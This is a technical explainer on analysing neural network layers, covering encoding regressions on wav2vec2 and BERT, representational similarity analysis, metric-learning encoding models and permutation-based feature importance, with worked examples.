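| Syntax | part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the syntax tree, total tree depth, word position, sentence length | one per category, plus four |
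| Lexicon | fastText word vector | 100 |

They fitted the regression to 80 percent of the roughly 230,000 speech frames or 180,000 text tokens and scored it on the remaining 20 percent. Every speaker appears in both parts, which is unavoidable because a column for one speaker cannot help predict activations for another. The speaker results therefore hold only for speakers in the training data.

The decoding accuracies quoted earlier, 94.5 percent for the speaker and 70.3 percent for the speech sound (phone), come from layers 12 and 9 of the base model, respectively. In layer 6, accuracy is higher for phones (69.8 percent) than for speakers (45.7 percent), but by layer 12 phone accuracy has dropped to 46.3 percent. From decoding alone, one might guess that layer 12 mostly represents who is speaking.

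In the encoding model, removing acoustics raises unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity does at every layer, including layer 12. Phonetics also contributes more than speaker identity. So although speaker identity is easy to decode from layer 12, it explains little of the variance in that layer's activations.

Overlap with the other blocks could hide a large speaker effect, since a voice's pitch is both an acoustic feature and part of the speaker's identity. Shen and colleagues tested for this by predicting the speaker from the other blocks. A linear classifier got 6.1 percent right from acoustics, 0.8 percent from phonetics and 7.1 percent from both. Always guessing the most common speaker gets about 0.4 percent. A 20-millisecond slice evidently carries some information about the voice, perhaps enough to tell high voices from low ones, but far too little to replace the speaker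 label.

Further training changes the result as expected. In the speech-recognition version, speaker identity contributes even less than in the base model, and in the upper layers phonetics contributes more and acoustics less. In the speaker-identification version, the ranking reverses. From about layer 7 upward, removing acoustics or phonetics makes almost no difference, whereas removing speaker identity raises unexplained variance to close to 100 percent. With all blocks present, unexplained variance in layers 9 to 12 is very low. Because the speaker columns can only predict one fixed vector per speaker, all frames from the same reader must have nearly the same vector in these layers, whatever the reader is saying. A decoding probe still recovers phones from those layers with non-trivial accuracy.

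Shen and colleagues trained this version on the same 100-hour collection of recordings from which they drew the frames for the regression, so the model had learned to tell these particular readers apart. When they ran the analysis on a publicly available speaker-identification version of wav2vec2, trained on a different dataset, the results looked much like those for the base model. They suggest that the unfamiliar data or a difference in training procedure may explain this. The reversal shows that an encoding model can detect a layer devoted to one property, but it doesn't show that speaker-identification training always produces such layers.

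### Syntax and vocabulary

For text, Shen and colleagues tested whether syntax adds anything once the encoding model has the words. In BERT and the two speech models tested here, the base and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2, removing either the syntactic features or the word vectors makes the predictions worse, so each explains some variance that the other does not. The word vectors contribute more than syntax in all three models, and both contribute more in BERT than in the speech models. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two later relatives of BERT, gave similar curves. The speech-recognition version of wav2vec2 has somewhat more total unexplained variance than the base version, even though syntax and word vectors both contribute more in it, so it is better to compare the gaps between curves than their heights.

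The finding shows that these layers hold some information about syntax that fastText vectors cannot predict linearly. It is weaker evidence for grammar in a narrower sense, because the syntax block includes a word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its input before any grammatical processing. Some of the block's contribution may come from this position vector alone. Removing only part of speech and grammatical relation, while keeping position in the model, would be a better test.

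The other reason is that 100 fastText numbers only partly control for word identity. A linear model can't use them to give every word its own arbitrary vector, so a part-of-speech label can improve the prediction just by correcting errors on particular words. A stricter control would give each frequent word its own column in the regression.

The measured contribution of a set of features can depend heavily on the control block. In a study of brain activity, *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) predicted the responses of two people looking at photographs and measured how much visual features add to a text description of the same picture. In brain areas that respond to places, vision added more to a short caption than to a long narrative. When they joined four captions to match the narrative's length, vision added less to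 the captions than to the narrative, even though the pictures, brain data and visual features were the same. A contribution "beyond vocabulary" likewise depends on how well the lexicon block describes the vocabulary.

### Blocks of unequal size

Removing a block also makes the regression smaller, so Shen and colleagues checked whether the smaller size alone could produce the gaps. Instead of deleting a block, they shuffled its rows among the frames, which keeps the number of columns but breaks their connection to the layer vectors. In the base and speaker-identification models, shuffling and deletion gave nearly the same curves at every layer. They ran this check only for the speaker experiment, with one random seed.

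The agreement is expected with so much data. Without a penalty, $p$ useless columns raise the error on new data by a fraction of roughly $p/n$, so 250 of them raise it by about 0.14 percent with 184,000 training frames. With 418 training sentences, which is 80 percent of the short-sentence dataset from the BERT study, 100 useless columns would raise the error by around 30 percent. A strong penalty reduces this increase, but the check is worth repeating when there are only a few hundred sentences.

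A larger block can explain more of a layer's variance simply because it has more columns, a more serious problem that shuffling doesn't address. A block with $k$ columns can move the prediction along at most $k$ independent directions in the layer. If a layer's variance were spread evenly over 768 directions, a single yes-or-no feature could explain at most 0.13 percent of the variance, however faithfully the model represented that feature, while a 100-column block could explain up to 13 percent. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which raises both limits but doesn't make them equal.

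Shen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which preserves as much of the variation as possible, to compress the word vectors to 25 numbers, and the lexicon block kept about 57 percent of its contribution. They tried this only on wav2vec2-base. They conclude that a substantial part of the contribution reflects the block's size. That may slightly understate the lexicon's role, because compression also discards real information about words, which could be exactly what the layer responds to. The experiment can't separate the effect of reducing the block's size from the effect of losing that information.

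$R^2$ depends on how the features are coded as well as on the number of columns. When Shen and colleagues replaced the probabilities of the speech sounds with a single best guess, coded as a one for that sound and zeros for the others, $R^2$ fell although the block described the same sounds.

Some rankings of blocks are still informative, because the bias is known to favor larger blocks. The most common speaker supplies only about 0.4 percent of the frames, so the speaker block must have roughly 250 columns or more. The acoustic block has only 25 but still contributes more at every layer of the base model, which makes its lead more convincing. The lexicon's lead over syntax lacks this support, because the lexical block is the larger and richer of the two.

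When the larger block ranks higher, the researcher can compress it to the size of the smaller one and check whether it still ranks higher. The researcher can also compare the block with random selections of the same number of columns. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment* does this for a set of semantic features, using ten random draws from the available features and a second baseline that matches their total variance. If the chosen block does no better than the random draws, its lead over a smaller block provides little evidence about its content.

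## Predicting the distances between sentences

An encoding model can also predict the distance between two sentences' layer vectors rather than the vectors themselves. If two sentences differ only in tense, the distance between their vectors shows how strongly the layer separates past from present, regardless of how many units are involved.

The squared distance is a sum over units, so the shifts of 0.036 in the earlier example add up to 768 × 0.036² ≈ 1, the same as if one unit alone had moved by 1. Rotating the whole layer doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't matter which units hold the information. This makes distances a good alternative to scoring units one at a time, but it is a weaker argument against regression on activations in general, because the pooled $R^2$ of the previous section has the same property.

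### Representational similarity analysis

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a way to compare objects with their mental representations, which have no common units. One compares the similarities among the objects with the similarities among the representations. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues brought the idea to neuroscience in 2008 as *representational similarity analysis* (RSA):

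1. Present $n$ stimuli to one system and compute the distance between its responses to every pair.
2. Do the same for a second system, or for a description of the stimuli.
3. Correlate the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances.

The length of the lists depends only on the number of stimuli, as *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) points out. RSA can therefore compare a layer of 768 units with a row of 12 labels. Step 3 often uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances, so squaring them doesn't change the result. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this fact in its proof that RSA depends only on pairwise distances.

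For example, combining present and past tense with singular and plural subjects gives four sentence types. Changing present to past moves the layer vector by 3, and changing singular to plural moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction.

| The two sentences differ in | Features that differ | Squared distance in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tense only | 1 | 9 |
| Number only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 10 |

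If the description counts the features that differ between two sentences, its Spearman correlation with the layer's distances is 0.87. The correlation is below 1 because the count gives tense and number equal weight, although they affect this layer's distances by different amounts.

The same weakness affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues ran RSA on many pairs of small networks trained on easy and hard features. Two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. A prominent feature can dominate the distances so much that a single similarity score provides little information about the other features.

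*Feature-reweighted RSA* learns a weight for each feature. With a weight of 9 for tense and 1 for number, the description reproduces all three squared distances. The weights also show which features the layer separates most. But an unrestricted regression can return a negative weight, which would predict a negative squared distance between two sentences that differ only in that feature. Jalouzot and colleagues designed the metric-learning encoding model (MLEM) to prevent negative weights and to allow for interactions between features.

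### How a metric-learning encoding model works

1. For each pair of sentences $i$ and $j$, compute the squared distance $D_{ij}^2$ between their layer vectors.
2. Write down the *feature-difference vector* $\Delta_{ij}$, with one entry per feature (0 or 1 if the feature is categorical).
3. Predict the squared distance from a symmetric table of weights $W$, with one row and one column per feature:

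$$\hat D_{ij}^2 = \Delta_{ij}^\top W \Delta_{ij} = \sum_f w_{ff}\,\Delta_f^2 + 2\sum_{f<g} w_{fg}\,\Delta_f \Delta_g$$

4. Choose the $W$ that minimizes the squared error over all pairs plus a ridge penalty,

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\hat D_{ij}^2 - D_{ij}^2\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

subject to the condition that $W$ is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $\Delta^\top W \Delta$ is never negative for any $\Delta$.

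5. Score the predictions on pairs of held-out sentences.

The diagonal entries $w_{ff}$ are the weights of single features, and each off-diagonal entry $w_{fg}$ applies only to pairs that differ in both $f$ and $g$. If the researcher assumes that all off-diagonal entries are zero, the prediction is a weighted sum and the problem becomes an ordinary regression with one row per pair, one column per feature and the squared distance as the target. The condition on $W$ then requires only that no weight is negative, which makes this a *non-negative least squares* problem. In the example, the fitted weights are 9 for tense and 1 for number.

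The published versions of the method differ in ways that affect how to read their results:

| Version | Weights | Fitting method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalouzot and colleagues, BERT study, 2024 | diagonal | ridge regression with non-negative weights | $R^2$ |
| Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues, early model comparison, 2024 | diagonal | ridge regression with non-negative weights | Spearman |
| Jalouzot and colleagues, short BERT paper, 2025 | diagonal | non-negative least squares | Spearman |
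| Jalouzot and colleagues, comparison of 43 models, 2026 | full | gradient descent on batches of pairs | Spearman |

Both 2024 versions first rescaled each layer's distances to run from 0 to 1, so that the same range of penalties would suit every layer. The rescaling divides all of a layer's weights by the same number, so their ranking within the layer doesn't change, but a weight of 0.1 may represent a larger shift in one layer than in another.

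The 2026 version fits the whole of $W$, which for 12 features has 12 diagonal entries and 66 distinct off-diagonal ones. To satisfy the condition on $W$, Jalouzot and colleagues write it as $LL^\top$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix (a Cholesky factor). The predicted squared distance is then $\lVert L^\top \Delta \rVert^2$, which can't be negative whatever numbers $L$ contains, so gradient descent can adjust them freely. The 7,680 sentences form about 29.5 million pairs, so training uses batches to avoid handling them all at once.

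This version also trains on the rank correlation instead of the squared error. It uses a smooth approximation of the ranks because exact ranks jump when two predicted distances swap places and stay constant otherwise, so they don't work for gradient descent.

Because the 2026 version is trained on ranks, its weights are not estimates of squared distances. In the example, weights of 2 and 1 put the pairs in the same order as weights of 9 and 1, so both score a perfect 1. With more features, the ranks constrain the weights more tightly, but multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes the order. It is better to compare features by how much accuracy falls when each one is shuffled.

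### When two features interact

English verbs mark number in the present ("she sings", "they sing") but usually not in the past ("she sang", "they sang"). A layer may therefore respond to combinations of tense and number as well as to each separately.

Suppose the layer in the example has a third direction, perpendicular to the other two. Present singular and past plural sentences are at one point along it, and present plural and past singular sentences are at another point 2 away. This direction adds 4 to the squared distance between two sentences when exactly one of the two features differs, and nothing when both differ.

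| The two sentences differ in | Without the interaction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tense only | 9 | 13 |
| Number only | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The full $W$ reproduces the new distances. The diagonal entries have to be 13 and 5, and a pair that differs in both requires $13 + 5 + 2w = 10$, so the off-diagonal entry is −4:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A diagonal $W$ cannot fit these distances. Sentences that differ in both features are closer together than sentences that differ only in tense, and no sum of non-negative weights can produce that order.

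For two yes-or-no features in a balanced dataset, the off-diagonal entry equals minus the squared length of the interaction, so it is never positive. A positive entry suggests that the features are correlated. If two such features have a correlation of 0.8 and each shifts the vector by 1 in the same direction, with no interaction, then most pairs of sentences that differ in both features have vectors 2 apart, and the off-diagonal entry is about +0.98. The correlation table is worth checking before calling an off-diagonal entry an interaction.

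Jalouzot and colleagues say that learning $W$ under this condition preserves the properties of a distance, including the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B). This is true for a diagonal $W$, which is what they used on BERT. With interactions and 0-or-1 differences, it can fail. Take three yes-or-no features and the sentences 000, 110 and 101. The matrix

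$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, but it gives a distance of 0 from the first sentence to the second, 0 from the second to the third, and 2 from the first to the third. Real Euclidean distances never do this, so such a $W$ would fit badly, and the importance scores don't rely on the triangle inequality. In practice, what the condition guarantees is that no predicted squared distance is negative.

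### What the weights have to do with variance

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, treat encoding analysis and RSA as complementary parts of one toolkit. For a simple dataset the connection is easy to derive. Suppose each yes-or-no feature $f$ shifts the layer vector by a fixed $s_f$, whatever the other features are:

$$h_i = \mu + \sum_f x_{if}\, s_f + e_i$$

Here $x_{if}$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $e_i$ is everything the features don't explain, with total variance $V$. Subtracting one sentence from another and squaring gives a term $\lVert s_f \rVert^2$ for each feature in which they differ. For every two features in which they differ, it also gives a cross term of $2\,s_f \cdot s_g$ with a plus or a minus sign. The sign is plus if both labels change in the same direction (present singular to past plural) and minus if they change in opposite directions (past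 singular to present plural). In a balanced dataset the two cases are equally common and cancel on average:

$$E\left[D_{ij}^2 \mid \Delta_{ij}\right] = 2V + \sum_f \Delta_f \lVert s_f \rVert^2$$

Each weight is the squared length of that feature's shift. This holds even if the shifts are not perpendicular. If tense and number moved the vector by 3 and 1 in the *same* direction, pairs that differ in both would have squared distances of 16 or 4. The average would still be 10 and the weights would still be 9 and 1, but the model's prediction for each of these pairs would be off by 6.

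Squaring the distances matters because the plain distances in the example are 3, 1 and about 3.16, and the first two don't add up to the third.

The regression also needs a constant term to absorb $2V$. The formula for $\hat D_{ij}^2$ has none, although most regression software adds one by default. Without a constant, the weights also have to account for the unexplained variation. If $V$ is 10 in the example, the squared distances average 29, 21 and 30, and the best weights without a constant are about 22.3 for tense and 14.3 for number. The weight for tense is then about 1.6 times the weight for number, instead of 9 times.

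A feature's contribution to the layer's variance follows from its weight and the share $q_f$ of pairs that differ in it:

$$\text{variance from } f = \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_f\, w_f$$

When every feature has two equally common values, $q_f$ is about one half and the variance is a quarter of the weight. Regression on activations and an MLEM then put the features in the same order. They can disagree when some values are rare or some features have more than two:

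| Feature | Weight | Share of pairs that differ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common values | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two values, one of them in a tenth of sentences | 9 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Five equally common values | 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The rare feature has the largest weight but the smallest variance, because few pairs differ in it.

When a feature has several values, its single weight averages the squared distances between them. If first and second person have a squared distance of 1, and third person has a squared distance of 9 from each, the weight for person is about 6.3 when all three are equally common. A regression on activations gives each value its own vector, so it preserves these differences in distance. It also preserves the direction of every shift, which an MLEM discards. A researcher needs that direction to move a layer vector from present to past and see how the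 model's output changes, and has to get it from a method other than an MLEM.

### The fit score is on a different scale

The $R^2$ of an MLEM is the share of variance in squared distances that it predicts. This can differ greatly from the share of variance it explains in the layer vectors. Suppose tense shifts the vector by a distance of 3, half the sentences are in the past tense, and the layer's total variance is 100. Tense then explains 2.25 percent of the variance in the vectors. If the remaining variance is Gaussian noise spread evenly over 768 directions, tense explains about 16 percent of the variance in squared distances, because the noise largely averages out when the squared differences are summed. If the same noise is spread over only 50 directions, tense explains about 1 percent.

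Jalouzot and colleagues support the method partly by comparing whole-layer models with separate MLEMs fitted to each of BERT's 9,216 units on the short sentences. The whole-layer models did better overall in every layer, which they take as evidence that at least some linguistic information is spread over many units. But if the noise is spread over 768 directions, an evenly spread tense feature would explain only about 0.03 percent of the variation in a single unit's squared differences, compared with 16 percent for the layer. The gap between layer and unit scores is what one would expect from a spread-out feature, but its size depends heavily on how the unexplained variation is distributed.

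Their other results show that the information is spread unevenly across units. From layer 4 onward, a growing number of units stood out, and these scored about as well as the whole layer. When Jalouzot and colleagues added units in order of their individual scores, the fit was best with between 10 and 100 of the 768. Further units probably added mostly differences unrelated to the listed features.

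### Tests on simulated data

Nobody knows the true weights for a real layer, so the only direct test of an MLEM is on simulated data, where the researcher sets them. A November 2025 revision of the BERT study runs this test and reports that the MLEM recovered the true importances better than feature-reweighted RSA did.

The derivation above suggests that such an advantage is more likely to be large when features interact, since feature-reweighted RSA has no terms for interactions. If the effects are additive and the features independent, feature-reweighted RSA and a diagonal MLEM fit the same weighted sum and should give nearly the same weights with enough data. The non-negativity condition helps when a true weight is zero, because it prevents the regression from returning a small negative value. Better results for MLEM on interacting features would therefore be little evidence of how its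 diagonal version compares with feature-reweighted RSA.

Learned weights also have a drawback, which *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) examines in simulated brain data. It compares the model that generated the responses with a rival in which one of the active features has been replaced. One analysis left the features unweighted. The other fitted a ridge regression from 20 stimulus features to each of 121 voxels, predicted the responses to held-out stimuli, and compared the similarities among the predicted responses with those among the observed responses. Reweighting improved the fit of both the correct model and its rival.

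When two features mostly occur together, such as "is a question" and "begins with 'who'", an MLEM that includes either one can predict the distances between sentences almost equally well. A high score therefore doesn't show that the analyst chose the right list of features.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested which measures could match each layer of a network to its counterpart in a network trained from a different random starting point. Linear encoding models failed, but a similarity measure with no fitted weights succeeded. The encoding models had no cross-validation, so overfitting may explain their failure. Overfitting is less of a danger for a diagonal MLEM with 12 weights than for a regression with a weight for every pair of units, provided the test sentences are really new.

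### Euclidean or cosine distance

The general definition of an MLEM allows any standard distance. The 2025 BERT paper by Jalouzot and colleagues uses Euclidean distance, for which the link to variance holds. The main alternative is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a feature that only makes a vector longer has no effect on it.

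One can reasonably argue for ignoring a vector's length because, in GPT-2 and most later models, each block rescales the layer vector to a standard size before computing with it. A difference in length alone therefore has little direct influence on what the block does.

If each vector is scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Cosine distance therefore already behaves like a squared distance, and squaring it, as a literal reading of the MLEM formula would require, breaks the additivity. For example, cosine distances of 0.09 for a difference in tense and 0.01 for a difference in number add up to 0.10 for a difference in both. The squares of the first two distances add up to 0.0082, but the square of 0.10 is 0.01.

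Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. For example, suppose two sentences have the vectors (100, −1.5) and (100, 1.5), and every sentence in the dataset shares the 100. Their Euclidean distance is 3 whether or not the researcher subtracts the average vector first. Their cosine distance is 0.00045 before subtraction and 2, the largest possible value, afterwards. Using cosine distance with and without centering is in effect running two different analyses, so researchers should report which one they used.

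The evidence is mixed on whether the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance matters. Lampinen and colleagues found the same biases with both distances in their small networks, so switching doesn't stop prominent features from dominating. In the simulations of *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, the choice did affect the outcome. Squared Euclidean distance is the easier default because its weights have a clear meaning. Repeating the fit with cosine distance takes little extra work and helps show whether a few outlier units are driving the result.

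### Pairs that share a sentence

The 522 short sentences form 135,981 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent observations. Each sentence appears in 521 pairs, so an unusual vector for one sentence affects 521 distances.

This makes ordinary standard errors far too small. Suppose half the 522 sentences are in the past tense, tense shifts the vector by 3, and the only other variation is a bell-shaped spread along the same direction with a standard deviation of 1. The weight for tense should be 9. A regression that treats the pairs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.04, but the estimate varies by about 0.53 from one sample of sentences to the next, nearly 15 times the standard error. A *p*-value computed from the pairs in the same way would be just as misleading.

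Held-out data need the same care. If the researcher assigns pairs at random to training and test sets, nearly every sentence in a test pair also appears in many training pairs. The split has to be made by sentence:

| Pairs, after an 80/20 split of 522 sentences | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences among the 418 for training | 87,153 | fitting |
| Both among the 104 for testing | 5,356 | scoring |
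| One of each | 43,472 | none |

A third of the pairs go unused, and the test set contains only 4 percent of all pairs instead of 20. The folds for choosing the penalty should also consist of sentences.

To estimate the uncertainty of a weight, the researcher can draw 522 sentences with replacement, leave out any pair made of two copies of the same sentence, refit the model, and repeat a few hundred times. If a grammar generates the sentences, an even simpler option is to generate several new sets and see how much the weights change. Sets that reuse the same few nouns and verbs will still make the results look more stable than they are, so some sets should use different words.

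## Measuring a feature's importance by shuffling it

An encoding model predicts from all its features at once, so its overall score doesn't show how much each one contributes. *Permutation importance* measures this by shuffling one feature's labels among the held-out sentences and recording how much worse the predictions become. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works with any regression.

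### The procedure

1. Fit the encoding model once on the training sentences.
2. Score its predictions on the test sentences.
3. Shuffle one feature's values among the test sentences, leaving the other features and the layer vectors in place.
4. Score the predictions again with the same weights, and subtract this score from the first.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles and average the differences.
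6. Restore the feature and move on to the next one.

If $S(X)$ is the score with the true labels and $X^{(j,b)}$ is the feature matrix after the $b$-th of $B$ shuffles of feature $j$, the importance is

$$I_j = S(X) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} S\left(X^{(j,b)}\right)$$

When $S$ is an error instead of an accuracy, the subtraction goes the other way.

The researcher has to shuffle all the columns of a feature together. Shuffling the three columns for person separately would make some subjects both first and third person and leave others with no person. If the regression includes a column for the product of tense and number, the researcher has to recompute it after shuffling tense.

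Reading the fitted weights is quicker than shuffling, but ridge regression spreads weight over correlated features, as the earlier example showed, and the weights don't reflect how often a feature varies. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a least-squares fit, shuffling a feature with weight $\beta$ raises the squared error by an average of $2\beta^2$ times the feature's variance. For a yes-or-no feature that is true of a share $p$ of the sentences and shifts the layer vector by a length $s$, the increase is $2p(1-p)s^2$. A feature that shifts the vector by 3 in one sentence out of fifty gives an increase of 0.35, while one that shifts it by 1 in half the sentences gives 0.5, so the feature with the smaller weight is more important by this measure.

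The factor of 2 appears because shuffling replaces the feature's value with one from another sentence, which does more than remove the feature. A model without the feature would predict the average, and its error would include the feature's variance once. Predicting from another sentence's value adds the same variance again.

Weights are also hard to compare between encoding models. Jalouzot and colleagues, who compared 43 language models, preferred permutation importance partly because it measures a drop in rank correlation, which is on the same scale for every model.

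### Two correlated features

For correlated features, the result depends on how the researcher makes a feature uninformative. Suppose a unit's activation is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + e$$

where both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and $e$ is unrelated noise. The encoding model has learned both weights correctly, so its only error is $e$.

*Marginal permutation* replaces $X_1$ with a value $X_1'$ from a random sentence. The error becomes $X_1 - X_1' + e$. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so the squared error rises by 2.

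*Conditional permutation* replaces $X_1$ with a value plausible given $X_2$. We can write $X_1 = 0.9X_2 + R$, where $R$ is the part $X_2$ can't predict and has variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The method swaps only $R$ for another sentence's $R'$, so the error becomes $R - R' + e$ and the squared error rises by 0.38.

A *leave-out refit* drops $X_1$ and fits the model again. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $1.9X_2$, which leaves an error of $R + e$, so the squared error rises by 0.19.

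| Correlation | Marginal permutation of $X_1$ | Conditional permutation of $X_1$ | Refit without $X_1$ | Refit without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

Marginal permutation measures how strongly the fitted model's predictions depend on $X_1$. The weight is 1 in every row, so the importance is always 2. The refit measures how much worse the best encoding model would be without labels for $X_1$. This difference is very small when $X_2$ is almost a copy of $X_1$.

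*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves that, for squared error, a feature's conditional permutation importance is twice its refit importance, whatever the shape of the regression function. The proof concerns the true regression function, so the relationship is only approximate for a fitted model.

When features are uncorrelated, all three measures rank them in the same order. The choice of measure therefore matters little for a dataset as well balanced as the relative-clause set.

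### Shuffling can create impossible sentences

Hooker and Mentch object to marginal permutation because it tests a model on inputs that can't occur. In a medical dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men, and the feature's measured importance then depends on what the model happens to predict for those records.

Linguistic features have similar dependencies. Suppose half the subjects in a dataset are nouns, which are always third person, and the other half are pronouns, split equally among the three persons. A third of all subjects are then first or second person. Shuffling person makes a third of the nouns first or second person, so a sixth of all test rows describe impossible combinations, such as a first-person noun in "The boy smile".

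To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 observations, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

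The cause is extrapolation. In a second simulation, the target depended only on $X_1$, but $X_2$ was strongly correlated with $X_1$. Where there was data, the random forest's predictions changed mostly with $X_1$, as they should. In regions without data (high $X_1$ with low $X_2$, or the reverse), each tree's predictions came from whichever training points its splits grouped with those regions, so the predictions changed with $X_2$ as well. Shuffling $X_2$ moved many points into these regions, which made $X_2$ look important. Neural networks fitted to the same kind of data gave widely varying predictions in these regions.

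Linear regression still ranked the features in the right order in the ten-feature simulation, despite the correlation. A linear model adds up the features' contributions in the same way whether their combination is real or impossible, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to a ridge regression without product columns or to a diagonal MLEM.

Adding interactions removes that protection. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with all pairwise products to Boston house prices. The model predicted held-out prices well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. Shuffling a feature that describes residential zoning raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. A restricted shuffle that kept the feature values plausible raised the error by 0.72, and the zoning feature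 was no longer the most important. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

The MLEM in the comparison of 43 models also includes interactions. It relies on the balanced dataset to avoid extrapolation, so fitting the same model to natural text would need more care.

### Shuffling only what the other features can't predict

Linear models can still produce false positives under marginal permutation. In the earlier ridge example, two features had a correlation of 0.9 and a unit's activation equalled the first, but the penalty gave the second a weight of 0.225. Shuffling the second feature raises the squared error by 0.11, about 11 percent of the unit's variance, although the unit doesn't respond to that feature. Scoring more test sentences doesn't help, because the false positive comes from the fitted weights.

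Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, derive this false importance for linear models in general and propose conditional permutation as the remedy:

1. Train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict feature $j$ from the other features.
2. For each test row, split the value of feature $j$ into the prediction and the residual.
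3. Shuffle the residuals among the test rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the encoding model on the reconstructed feature, with all the other features unchanged, and record the rise in squared error for each row.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then average over shuffles and rows.

In the ridge example, this gives the second feature an expected importance of zero. The reconstructed feature has the same relationship to the first feature as the original, and the activation depends only on the first feature, so the errors have the same distribution as before.

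Chamma and colleagues tested both kinds of shuffling on simulated data with 300 observations and 100 variables in ten correlated blocks, using a neural network as the regression model. As the correlations rose to 0.8, marginal permutation produced too many false positives, meaning irrelevant variables that appeared significant, while conditional permutation kept the false positive rate at the intended 5 percent. Both methods ranked relevant variables above irrelevant ones almost equally well, so the main advantage of conditional permutation in this experiment was in deciding which importances differ from zero.

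Residuals are hard to use with most linguistic features. If the second model predicts 0.7 for a feature coded 0 or 1, adding another row's residual can give 1.4, which isn't a valid label. Chamma and colleagues also describe drawing values from the leaves of a random forest, which gives valid labels. The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) provides two tree-based samplers that handle categorical and numerical features together.

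A simpler option for generated sentences is to shuffle within groups. Shuffling the person feature separately among the pronouns and among the nouns never produces a first-person noun. But the groups must not be too small. Grouping by twelve yes-or-no features gives 4,096 possible combinations, so nearly every one of 104 test sentences would be alone in its group and shuffling would change almost nothing. Burk and colleagues' package lets the researcher condition on a subset of features, which could be only those that overlap in the correlation table.

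Conditional permutation has a practical advantage over refitting because its second model, which predicts one linguistic feature from the others, doesn't use the layer vectors. A researcher can train this model once per feature and reuse it for every layer of every language model, whereas a leave-out refit must be repeated for each layer.

### Checking whether a shuffle is safe

Even residual shuffling can produce points outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example with two features that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, in which some reconstructed values fall below 0 or above 1. They instead replace each value with the normal quantile of its rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back to the original scale. They prove that this preserves the data's distribution if the features' ranks depend on each other as those of jointly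 normal variables do (a Gaussian copula).

This suits word frequency or sentence length. It does little for a yes-or-no feature, where almost all ranks are tied.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test of whether the marginal shuffle, which takes little compute, is safe to use. The test applies to random forests, which predict from the training points that share a leaf with the new point. It measures how far a shuffled point lies from those training points and compares this distance with the one after shuffling an added random feature that is independent of everything else. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.75, the $p$-values for that pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median $p$-values for the independent features were above 0.5. The test loses power when there are many features, because all distances become similar.

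A ridge regression or an MLEM has no leaves, so it needs other checks. One is to count the shuffled rows whose combination of labels never occurs in the training data. In the example with person, a sixth of the rows had such a combination. Another check, used by Borgonovo and colleagues, is to compare the spread of the predictions before and after shuffling. In the house-price regression, marginal shuffling gave the predictions a long, heavy tail, and the restricted shuffle removed most of it.

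### The case against conditional scores

In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) accept that marginal shuffling forces extrapolation but consider the underestimates from conditional shuffling just as worrying. In the table above, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 reduces the conditional importance of $X_1$ from 2 to 0.04, although a change of 1 in $X_1$ still changes the activation by 1. The lower value would understate how much $X_1$ matters in a later dataset without that correlation.

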